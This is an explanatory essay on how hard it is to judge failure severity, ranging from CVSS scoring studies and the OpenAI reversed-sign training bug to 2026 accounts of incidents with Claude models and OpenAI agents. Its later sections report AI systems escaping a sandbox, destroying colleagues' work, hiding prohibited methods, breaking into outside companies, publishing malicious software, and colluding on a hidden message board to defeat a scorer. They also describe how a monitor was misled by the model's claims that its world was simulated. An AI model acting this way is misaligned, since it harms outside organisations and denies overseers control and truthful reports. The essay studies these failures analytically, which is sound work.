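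In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four weaknesses each, using version 3.1. One weakness let an attacker hide code in a web page, and the code ran when somebody visited the page. Participants had to say whether the attack needed any action by a user. Under the official guidance, visiting the page counts as an action, but only 58% answered that way.

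Agreement was worst on Scope, the question of whether an attack on one component can affect others beyond its security boundary. Of the eight questions, this one probably comes closest to measuring reach. Participants split about 60 to 40 on each of the five weaknesses checked, and agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in late 2023, replaced the question with separate ones about damage to other systems.

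When 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again nine months later, 68% changed the severity level of at least one, and 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the officially correct answers. Consulting the documentation while scoring helped, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

The study probably overstates how inconsistent CVSS is overall, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked questions that experts had called difficult. About 80% of participants still found CVSS useful. Some may have had an answer in mind before they started, and one admitted to choosing an attack method arbitrarily because it brought the score down to "low".

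Even if evaluators agreed perfectly on the base score, it would leave out much of what determines harm. By definition, it covers only qualities of a weakness that stay the same wherever the software is used, so a weakness gets the same score in a hospital as on a test machine. Evaluators can adjust for the setting with optional scores, but only 55% of the participants used any of these at work. Critics cited by Wunder and colleagues also object that CVSS does not account for consequences for human life, for example from a weakness in a medical device.

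### Better models and more context

These studies don't show that AI can't judge severity. Kanatov and colleagues tested small language models from 2024, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and gave them only the text of each report. A stronger model that could also read the code and the project's history would very likely do better.

These labels make it hard to measure how much better. If reporters disagree about half of the duplicates, even a perfect judge of severity would often fail to match the label on record. A model could get a higher score by learning labelers' habits, such as which teams call everything critical, without predicting damage any better.

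A label is also usually a judgement about how urgently a project should deal with a bug, which is different from how much harm the bug does. Mashhadi and colleagues note that the label can depend on the project's timeline. A bug that developers catch before release may be labelled critical without ever harming anyone. Labels can change as people learn more, and the Eclipse data doesn't show which ones did. To test whether a model can predict harm, researchers would need records of the harm each failure did, such as hours of outage or the amount of data lost, which none of these studies had. Even those records would contain few examples of the worst failures, which matter most to the expected loss.

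There is better evidence that context helps with a related problem, predicting which faults in Python programs will get past testing and reach users. In *Will It Break in Production?*, De Rosa and Liguori (2026) trained language models to do this, but the models found only about 30% of those faults. Simpler models that used measurements of the code and its history found 85% to 90%. The most useful measurements included the code's age, how much it had changed and how active its developers were, none of which can be determined from the code alone.

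The improvement is smaller than it sounds. The simpler models had F1 scores of 71% to 73%, but a model that flagged every fault would score 67% on a balanced dataset like this one. The simpler models' scores imply that only about six in ten of the faults they flagged reached users. Even a fault that reaches users may do very little damage.

Ariane 5 is stronger evidence that context matters. The supplier tested the inertial reference units rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the units with software that imitated them. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board concluded that such a test could have revealed the problem before launch. The necessary information existed, and an AI model that had all of it might well have identified the problem.

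But the prediction would have been about that code in that rocket. For code in general, much of the context may not exist yet. Programmers who write a mathematics library can't know every program that will use it. Someone reviewing CrowdStrike's software in February 2024 could have found the missing field and guessed that it might crash a computer, but couldn't have read the update that the company would send in July. The number of computers affected depended on how CrowdStrike later chose to release its updates. There are also formal limits on predicting what arbitrary code will do, however good the model is.

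Alannsary (2025), in *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AI-ODC)*, proposes a five-level severity scale based on what the system is for, whether the harm can be reversed and how widely the failure spreads. An error in a system that diagnoses illnesses could be catastrophic on this scale, while a similar error in an entertainment app would rank low. Anyone using the scale therefore has to look beyond the code and know where the system will run.

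Severity is difficult to judge from the code of a self-improving system, because the system can change the setting in which its older code runs. A clean-up script that could once delete only test files becomes more dangerous if a later version of the system has access to a company's backups. A reviewer who compared the script in the two versions would find no difference, so someone would have to reassess it each time the system gained a new permission.

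## A reversed sign in OpenAI's 2019 language model

The severity of a fault can also depend on another fault in the same program. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write cheerful text when a change to their code reversed two plus or minus signs. One reversal alone would have made the model write gibberish. Together, they made it write fluent, sexually explicit text, even when it had to continue an innocent passage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the incident in a single paragraph.

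### How the training worked

The researchers began with a version of GPT-2, a language model already trained to predict text from the web and from books. They gave it a short excerpt from a book, and it wrote the next 24 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Paid raters picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of the same excerpt. The researchers told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it even if it was cheerful.

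People could not rate all two million continuations that GPT-2 wrote during a training run. The researchers therefore trained another model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices and give each continuation a score, r. They then used *reinforcement learning*, a kind of trial and error, to make GPT-2 more likely to write continuations with high scores.

High scores don't guarantee sensible text. When the researchers trained a model on an automatic measure of positive sentiment and nothing else, it wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

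R = r − β × log(π/ρ)

Here ρ is the probability that the original model would write a given continuation, π is the probability that the model in training would write it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If training makes a continuation 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is about 6.9β. The raters judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. With the correct signs, raters preferred the trained model to the original for 88% of excerpts.

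### One reversed sign or two

OpenAI has not published the faulty code. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script written mainly by Jai, offers a plausible reconstruction. The programmer may have deleted one minus sign from a piece of code that the program used twice, once to calculate the penalty and once to calculate the combined reward. That would have changed the objective as follows:

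- Intended: r − β log(π/ρ)
- Combined reward reversed: −r + β log(π/ρ)
- Combined reward and penalty both reversed: −(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

If only the combined reward is reversed, the penalty becomes a bonus for writing text that the original model would almost never write, and nearly all such text is gibberish. If the penalty is reversed as well, its two reversals cancel, so training keeps the model fluent again. But the score r is reversed only once, so training pushes the model toward the text that raters liked least.

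An invented example with four possible continuations shows the difference. It uses β = 0.5, and the last three columns give how often a perfectly trained model would write each continuation.

| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Intended objective | Combined reward reversed | Both reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sentence | 90% | 0 | 15% | 0% | 18% |
| Cheerful sentence | 9% | 2 | 85% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
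| Explicit sentence | 1% | −3 | Under 0.1% | 0% | 82% |
| A string of gibberish | 1 in a billion | 0 | Almost 0% | 100% | Almost 0% |

Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the best possible model under the intended objective: π is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). The cheerful sentence then has a weight of 0.09 × e⁴ ≈ 4.9, compared with 0.9 for the plain one. After both reversals, r becomes −r, and the explicit sentence has a weight of 0.01 × e⁶ ≈ 4.0. If only the combined reward is reversed, the model does best by always writing the continuation with the highest −r + β log(1/ρ), which is about 10.4 for the gibberish and 5.3 for the explicit sentence.

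The raters did their job correctly throughout. According to Writer, their ratings kept updating the reward model during the run, so each low rating for explicit text trained it to score such text lower, and the reversed sign meant the language model was rewarded for producing it. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only once training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line, would have let any rater stop the run.

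OpenAI fixed the code and trained new models, so the damage was a discarded training run and the text the raters had to read. It was this small because the model could only write a sentence or so at a time, for people whose job was to judge it. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output", but this can only mean bad by the raters' standards, and there are much worse things than explicit text.

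The incident shows that a tiny coding mistake can make a capable model produce exactly what its designers told raters to reject, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens or how much damage it would do in a system with greater influence.

### Why optimisation amplifies faults

A fault in a program that follows fixed steps usually makes its output worse in a limited way. If OpenAI had instead used a filter to block explicit text, and the filter had stopped working, the model in the invented example would have gone back to writing explicit sentences 1% of the time. With the reversed objective, that model wrote them 82% of the time, because training searched for them and made them more likely.

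An *optimiser* is a program that searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. If the objective is wrong, a better optimiser does more harm. Lowering β lets the model move further from the original in search of a higher score. With the intended objective, reducing β from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 increases the share of cheerful sentences from 42% to 85% to 99.7%. With both signs reversed, the same reductions increase the share of explicit sentences from 18% to 82% to 99.9%.

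According to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), earlier AI safety researchers made the general argument that AI systems will do more harm if people get better at building optimisers but not at avoiding or correcting mistakes in the objectives. For this reason, some researchers have proposed limiting how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers on the idea.

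Amplifying a fault does not always make it dangerous, though. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and some raters seem to have checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. The models learned to copy 98% of the sentences in their news summaries straight from the source, and 71% in their Reddit summaries. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Training had again amplified a mistake in the objective, but the resulting summaries were dull and usually true.

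### When an objective leaves something out

The objective in the sign incident was backwards. More often, an objective includes some things people want and leaves out others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this case mathematically. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and more of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing indefinitely. A machine optimises a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of the attributes, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

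Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality most easily, so the proxy is the sum of those two. The table follows the system from an invented starting point, assuming no value can fall below zero.

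| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage, so someone who looked only at it would think the system was still improving even after the system had lost all of its early gains. A test at the halfway point would also have been accurate and encouraging, because the system was better then than at the start.

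The loss in this example is small because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their theorem applies when, for any utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is *compact*. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, utility eventually falls below any level you choose, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

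For instance, suppose people want a + b to be as large as possible, subject to eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2, and both values start at 0. An optimiser whose proxy is a alone can never raise it above ln 2, or about 0.69, but it will keep reducing b for smaller and smaller gains in a. The total ends at about −9.3 if b can fall to −10, and at about −999.3 if b can fall to −1,000. The objective is equally wrong in both cases, but the severity depends on how far the optimiser can reduce b.

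The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that nobody changes the proxy or switches the machine off, and that the machine never stops optimising. Few real systems run like this, so I think the theorem is best read as a warning about leaving an optimiser alone with a fixed objective. It also gives no indication of how long the harm would take.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the machine keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the recommendation example, this would prevent any harm but also any improvement, because holding diversity and well-being at 7 each leaves no room to increase the other two attributes. The remedy is also hard to apply, since designers may not know what they have left out. OpenAI's penalty was a rough version of it. The penalty preserved fluency, which the raters' scores left out, and because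 it kept doing so after the bug, the output was worse than gibberish.

Another remedy is for people to keep updating the proxy. At the start of the example, one more point of revenue uses much less of the shared limit than one more point of diversity, so it makes sense to favour revenue and quality. Once all four values reach 5, people should stop the machine because there is nothing left to gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that well-chosen updates can guarantee improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. OpenAI's training run didn't meet the speed condition because it finished before anyone woke up.

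Combining the two remedies gives the best results. People can first let the machine trade revenue against diversity while keeping the rest constant, which brings both to 5 and the total to 18. They can then do the same with quality and well-being, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible.

### Whether bugs usually just degrade performance

Many people who train AI systems think that sign errors like OpenAI's are unusual, and that most bugs just make a system work less well. Two commenters debated this under *Another take on agent foundations*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong. The post argued that self-improving AI systems will need something close to mathematical proof that their changes are safe.

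The more optimistic of the two commenters didn't expect powerful AI systems to look like programs that explicitly maximise a single objective. If they don't, making one component worse would probably make the system less competent and be unlikely to turn it against people. Even systems trained by reinforcement learning, which come closest to explicit maximisers, can do well despite serious bugs. OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2 got a negative reward for reaching level 25, when it should have been positive, and still played well. The commenter thought a typical bug was a missing minus sign in a term that is usually small, so that the system learns a bit less efficiently until somebody notices and fixes it.

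The optimist also thought that a system could change itself safely without a proof. It could make a copy of itself, apply the change to the copy and see how the copy did on a range of problems. If a change passed these tests but made the system slightly worse, the system would still be competent enough to notice and undo it. An AI system would have this advantage over people, who can't test changes to their own brains on a copy first.

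The critic suspected that many of the serious bugs that don't break a program are pairs of errors that cancel out. For example, a programmer might write a program to maximise a number it should minimise, but also get the number's sign wrong, so the program works as intended. If someone then fixes only one of the errors, the program will learn to do the opposite of its job.

The optimist replied that anyone who fixed only one error would notice the problem immediately, and would either restore the old version or find the other error. I think this is usually right. If somebody had corrected only one of OpenAI's two signs, the model would have written gibberish, and any rater would have noticed.

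But restoring the old version leaves both errors in place. An automatic check that accepts only changes that improve performance would also reject either half of the repair, because each half alone makes the program worse. How soon someone must notice a bug depends on what the system can do in the meantime. OpenAI noticed its bug after one training run, which was soon enough for a model that could only write short passages of text.

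The critic also worried about changes to the part of a system that evaluates changes, and mentioned Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that sometimes broke itself so badly that its programmer had to restart it. A system might also misjudge how much a change would affect. It could approve a long series of changes that each looked worthwhile, even though approving changes this way would probably end in disaster. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious error, 1,000 changes have about a 63% chance of introducing at least one.

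The optimist would not accept that figure as the chance of disaster, because a capable system would keep checking its work and correct most errors before they did much harm. The disagreement depends largely on whether an error leaves the system able to correct it. A system can still correct a bug that slows down its learning, but it may not be able to correct a bug in its objective if it uses that same objective to decide what needs correcting.

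### The odds of a catastrophic sign error

OpenAI's incident led to a 2020 forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether a sign error could cause an outcome worse than human extinction. The person who started it pointed out that a powerful AI system with a reversed goal might seek whatever people most want to avoid.

One commenter estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a system that starts out knowing nothing, and trains on the reverse of the intended objective, would kill everyone before people noticed the problem. The commenter had made this mistake many times, and the system had failed to learn. If a system did start to learn something bad, the commenter thought, people would turn it off long before it was capable enough to stop them.

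Another participant first estimated the chance at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered it by about a factor of ten because of this argument. The remaining reasons for worry included that an AI system might learn faster than expected, that the people in charge might be grossly negligent, and that a sign error had already happened at a major AI company.

The gap between these estimates matters because the severity is so high. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, a probability of one in a million would mean an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and 1 in 30,000 would mean about 270,000. Neither estimate comes from data, and the commenter who gave the lower one admitted that they didn't go lower partly because they were uncomfortable with very small probabilities.

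There is good reason to expect a reversed goal to be less harmful than it sounds, because a system could produce the worst possible outcome for people only if it had an almost perfect description of what they value, with just the sign wrong. Reversing a poor description would give a poor description of what people hate. The system would also have to do everything else well. One commenter argued that a subtle flaw nobody is looking for is more dangerous than a sign error that many people have already warned about. Others expected independent checks to catch a reversed reward before it could control a whole system. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* includes the argument that several systems, rather than one trained from start to finish, would probably run the economy.

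I am less convinced by the argument about systems that start out knowing nothing. GPT-2 had already learned to write before the faulty training began, which is why it could produce fluent explicit text instead of failing to learn. Developers still usually train a model to predict large amounts of text before they use reinforcement learning, and the models are now far more capable at that point than GPT-2 was. The commenter who gave the one-in-a-million estimate accepted that this sort of bug seemed possible if developers gave a programmed goal to a system that already knew a lot about the world, and the system interpreted the goal literally. But the commenter doubted that AI would develop that way, and thought that if it did, the main worry should be whether people could specify the goal at all.

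Current practice falls somewhere between these cases. A modern model already knows a great deal when reinforcement learning starts, but the training changes its behaviour gradually, so developers who are watching have a chance to notice a reversed reward. One participant pointed out that an hour or so of extra code review might have prevented OpenAI's bug. This evidence doesn't support a precise probability, but it suggests that the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers monitor training and how capable the model already is.

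### What a system counts as a flaw

A system that could understand and rewrite itself may still not remove a fault like a reversed sign. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* is a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous for humanity. They expect an AI system to fix whatever it sees as a flaw, which may not be what people see as one. They compare it to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, and who would probably become more dangerous rather than kinder.

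They also think self-repair could make things worse. Even if developers gave a system some humane goals, it might decide on reflection that it preferred others. A system that didn't already care about human welfare would have no reason to make itself care.

This argument rests on analogy, not experiments, and assumes that future systems will have preferences about what they become. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that today's AI systems can't remake themselves as they please, because they don't understand their own weights. A system might also want to follow its developers' intentions, and would then treat any departure from them as a flaw. OpenAI's incident does little to show whether developers can reliably build such a system.

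The argument applies more directly to automated tests, which can go wrong even if the program has no preferences. Suppose a self-improving program had OpenAI's reversed objective and tested each proposed change on a copy of itself, as the optimist recommended. If it scored the copy with the same objective, a copy with the signs corrected would write cheerful text and get a low score, so the program would reject the repair. A copy that wrote even more explicit text would pass. The test could catch the fault only if it used a separate measure of success that the program couldn't change.

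## Claude Mythos Preview: fewer failures, greater risk

The forum debates of 2018 and 2020 were mostly about systems that did not exist yet. By 2026, AI companies had agents working for hours at a time on the companies' own computers, and had begun to measure how often those agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview concludes that, on nearly every measure the company had, this was the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. The card also concludes that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model Anthropic had released.

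Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. It could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of partners, for use in defending software. Anthropic's own staff had been using early versions widely since 24 February.

Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would, despite being more careful. Clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs, and a skilled guide can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of the mountain.

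Anthropic believes that greater capability raises the risk in three ways. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad motive or misunderstands a request. It often chooses methods an average user would not have thought of, so its mistakes are harder to spot. And because it usually works well, people give it more permissions and supervise it less closely.

These effects can outweigh a lower failure rate, so the more capable model can do more damage on average, as System B does in the first section.

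### How often Mythos Preview misbehaved

In one test, Anthropic used another AI model to imitate a company's live computer systems. Mythos Preview had to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask for guidance, and could do so by destructive means. It took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. Opus 4.6, two other Claude models and an early version of Mythos Preview all did worse on both measures.

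Other comparisons with Opus 4.6 also show fewer failures. Anthropic found that deception-related behaviour fell by more than half, as did the success rate of testers who tried to get the model's help with something harmful. The table gives some of the rates for Mythos Preview, though those for staff use come mostly from earlier versions.

| Behaviour | Where Anthropic looked for it | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
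| Destructive action | A simulation that tempted the model | 0.3% of tests |
| Getting more access than the task allowed | Training | About 0.2% of episodes |
| Trying to get round a restriction | Use by Anthropic's staff | Under 0.01% of responses |
| Clear dishonesty | Use by Anthropic's staff | Under 0.0002% of responses |

These rates are hard to compare because their units differ. An agent may give hundreds of responses in one session. If each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including an attempt to get round a restriction, a session of 100 responses has about a 1% chance of including at least one.

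Mythos Preview did worse than earlier models in a few tests. In one of them, outside testers gave it the record of an agent that had already begun to sabotage AI safety research and asked it to carry on from there. The later of the two versions they tested continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The situation is artificial because in real use a model would have to start the sabotage itself, which Mythos Preview never did in the tests where it began from scratch.

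Anthropic's broadest test combines rate and severity in one score. An AI investigator puts the model through about 2,300 simulated situations, and an AI judge scores its behaviour on a scale that goes up to 10. Averaging these scores can hide a rare severe failure. If a harmless session scores 1, a model with one session at 10 and the rest at 1 averages 1.004. A model with 100 sessions at 2 and the rest at 1 averages 1.04, so it looks worse even though it never did anything serious.

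### A few dozen incidents

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model. In one, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation that no longer gave useful results. The model stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it put a user's internal technical work on a public website, which the user had not wanted.

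In one test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox, a computer that testers had sealed off from the outside, and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

Early versions occasionally tried to hide what they had done. One accidentally got the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. It then worked out its own answer, and reasoned that this answer should not be suspiciously accurate.

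All the most severe incidents involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic then changed the training and has not seen the final version behave as badly, although that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The incidents remain good evidence that severity can rise while the failure rate falls, because even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6.

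It is less clear how much severity rose. Anthropic judged each incident separately and did not use a severity scale. The shutdown destroyed other people's work, while the escape did little direct damage and was alarming mainly because it revealed what the model could do. Aviation classifies the severity of failures by their effects, so its classes would separate these two kinds of concern. Without a similar scale, outsiders can't check how much worse these incidents were than those involving Opus 4.6.

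### The 24-hour test and the risk report

Anthropic had tried to find such behaviour before giving its staff the model. For the first time, it held a new model back from most internal use for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests. The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model and Anthropic was monitoring it.

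Anthropic gives several reasons. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur in very long sessions, which are hard to simulate convincingly. Only a small group had access during the test, and they gave the model fewer kinds of task than it would get in normal use. The short deadline also encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

Early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. That rarity alone would have made the behavior hard to catch in testing. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 100,000.

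Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released the same day as the system card, rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". For this rating, Anthropic considered how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It focused on very large harms, such as a catastrophe made more likely because a model inside an AI company could secretly distort safety research.

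The risk report excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people. An honest mistake caused the Ariane 5 software failure, and a model that writes more of the world's important code will have more opportunities to make a similar one. The system card lists dangerous misunderstandings of users' requests among the reasons capable models are riskier, but the "very low" rating does not cover those that are honest mistakes.

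Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of care would be inadequate for much more capable models.

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and a much longer analysis.

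In each case, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional target and find a secret piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. As is usual in such exercises, the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off.

| Model | What it did to real systems | What it seemed to believe | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
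| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information | The machine was part of the exercise | The model reached its usage limit |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account | The company was real, but attacking it was allowed | The model lost access |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts and downloaded files | The internet was a replica | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
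| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, then entered a security company's live database | The internet was a simulation | The session timed out |

The damage from Mythos 5 was limited partly by luck. Fifteen outside machines installed its software, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for threats. The site that hosted the software removed it within an hour. The software could have done far more harm if ordinary programmers had installed it.

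The failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found the same four incidents and no others as bad. These involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, and among those the rate was about one in 1.3 million. But when Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise Mythos 5 had been doing, the model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs.

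Anthropic also ran this simulation on other models and gave them ordinary technical tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox. In the table, severely harmful actions include planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
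| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

More capable models did not always fail less often. Mythos 5 was far more harmful in the security exercise than older models, but its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1, never tried to leave the sandbox. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an AI investigator was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

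Later system cards describe milder cases of the same reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business simulation after earlier calling it unethical. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that newer models still sometimes reason their way past a rule, but much less often than older ones.

### How a false belief made the damage worse

A model that thinks it is in a simulation has little reason to avoid harming people. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated, and explained away evidence that it was real. For instance, when security companies' machines installed its software, it treated the machines as scripted characters in the exercise.

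To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but during the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the system as real after only about 1% of its actions.

Correcting the belief was not enough to stop the attack. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of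 replays.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission. It already thought the company was real, and further proof made almost no difference. It acted against the company in 69% of unmodified replays, 23% of replays with a notice that access was not permitted, and none of the replays with a direct instruction to stay out.

The false belief could also have delayed discovery. Anthropic later gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its monitoring systems, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's statements about a simulation persuaded it that nothing real was at risk. With those statements removed, it flagged about half. (Newer monitors that can block an action before it happens did catch the behaviour reliably.)

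Models can also cause trouble when testers deliberately give them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### What 1,200 agents could do together

All of Anthropic's break-ins involved models working alone. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, describes how it happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to about 1,300 transcripts.

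OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program to get a secret code, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

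These agents also acted on a false belief. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks, and submitting those codes would have earned them full marks. They held back because they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to defeat it, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

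The large number of agents made a break-in more likely. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a system, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will succeed. The message board also made a break-in more severe, because it made one agent's discovery available to all the others. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on one of Hugging Face's servers and posted it on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By the next morning, the agents had reached private databases and much of the company's internal network.

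Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results might help the others cheat. That risk would make no sense for an agent working alone. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done by itself.

The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. There had been a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage at OpenAI. The company paused some tests and erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

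### Whether people simply gave the models too much access

In tests that isolated a model's choices from its abilities, every version of Mythos Preview looked less risky than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the newer model's greater risk to its new abilities and the new uses they make possible. This partly supports the argument that the models became safer and only their owners became less careful. If greater access were the whole explanation, people could reduce the risk again by removing permissions.

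The break-ins partly support this view. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so a model with an open internet connection could do serious harm without Mythos Preview's abilities. That model had even tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the set-up prevented it. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the set-up had kept the models off the internet as intended.

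But a capable model may gain access that nobody gave it. Early versions of Mythos Preview obtained passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, though they were not even supposed to be able to communicate. Limiting permissions reduces severity only if the limits hold, and they are less likely to hold against a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software.

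The lower failure rate also partly causes the greater access, because owners are more willing to drop time-consuming approvals when an agent rarely makes mistakes.

### Whether the companies' own accounts are reliable

Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling its models well aligned, and it used its own models as investigators and judges in many of the tests. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set, its researchers also found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, so the model's good behaviour there may not fully carry over to real use.

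Some of the evidence is more independent. Anthropic compared an early version of Mythos Preview with other companies' models on a public set of tests, with Google and OpenAI models among the judges, and the early version ranked at or near the top. Anthropic's claim of greater risk is also more believable than its praise of the model, since the claim gives customers a reason for caution. But it could still help the company by advertising the model's power.

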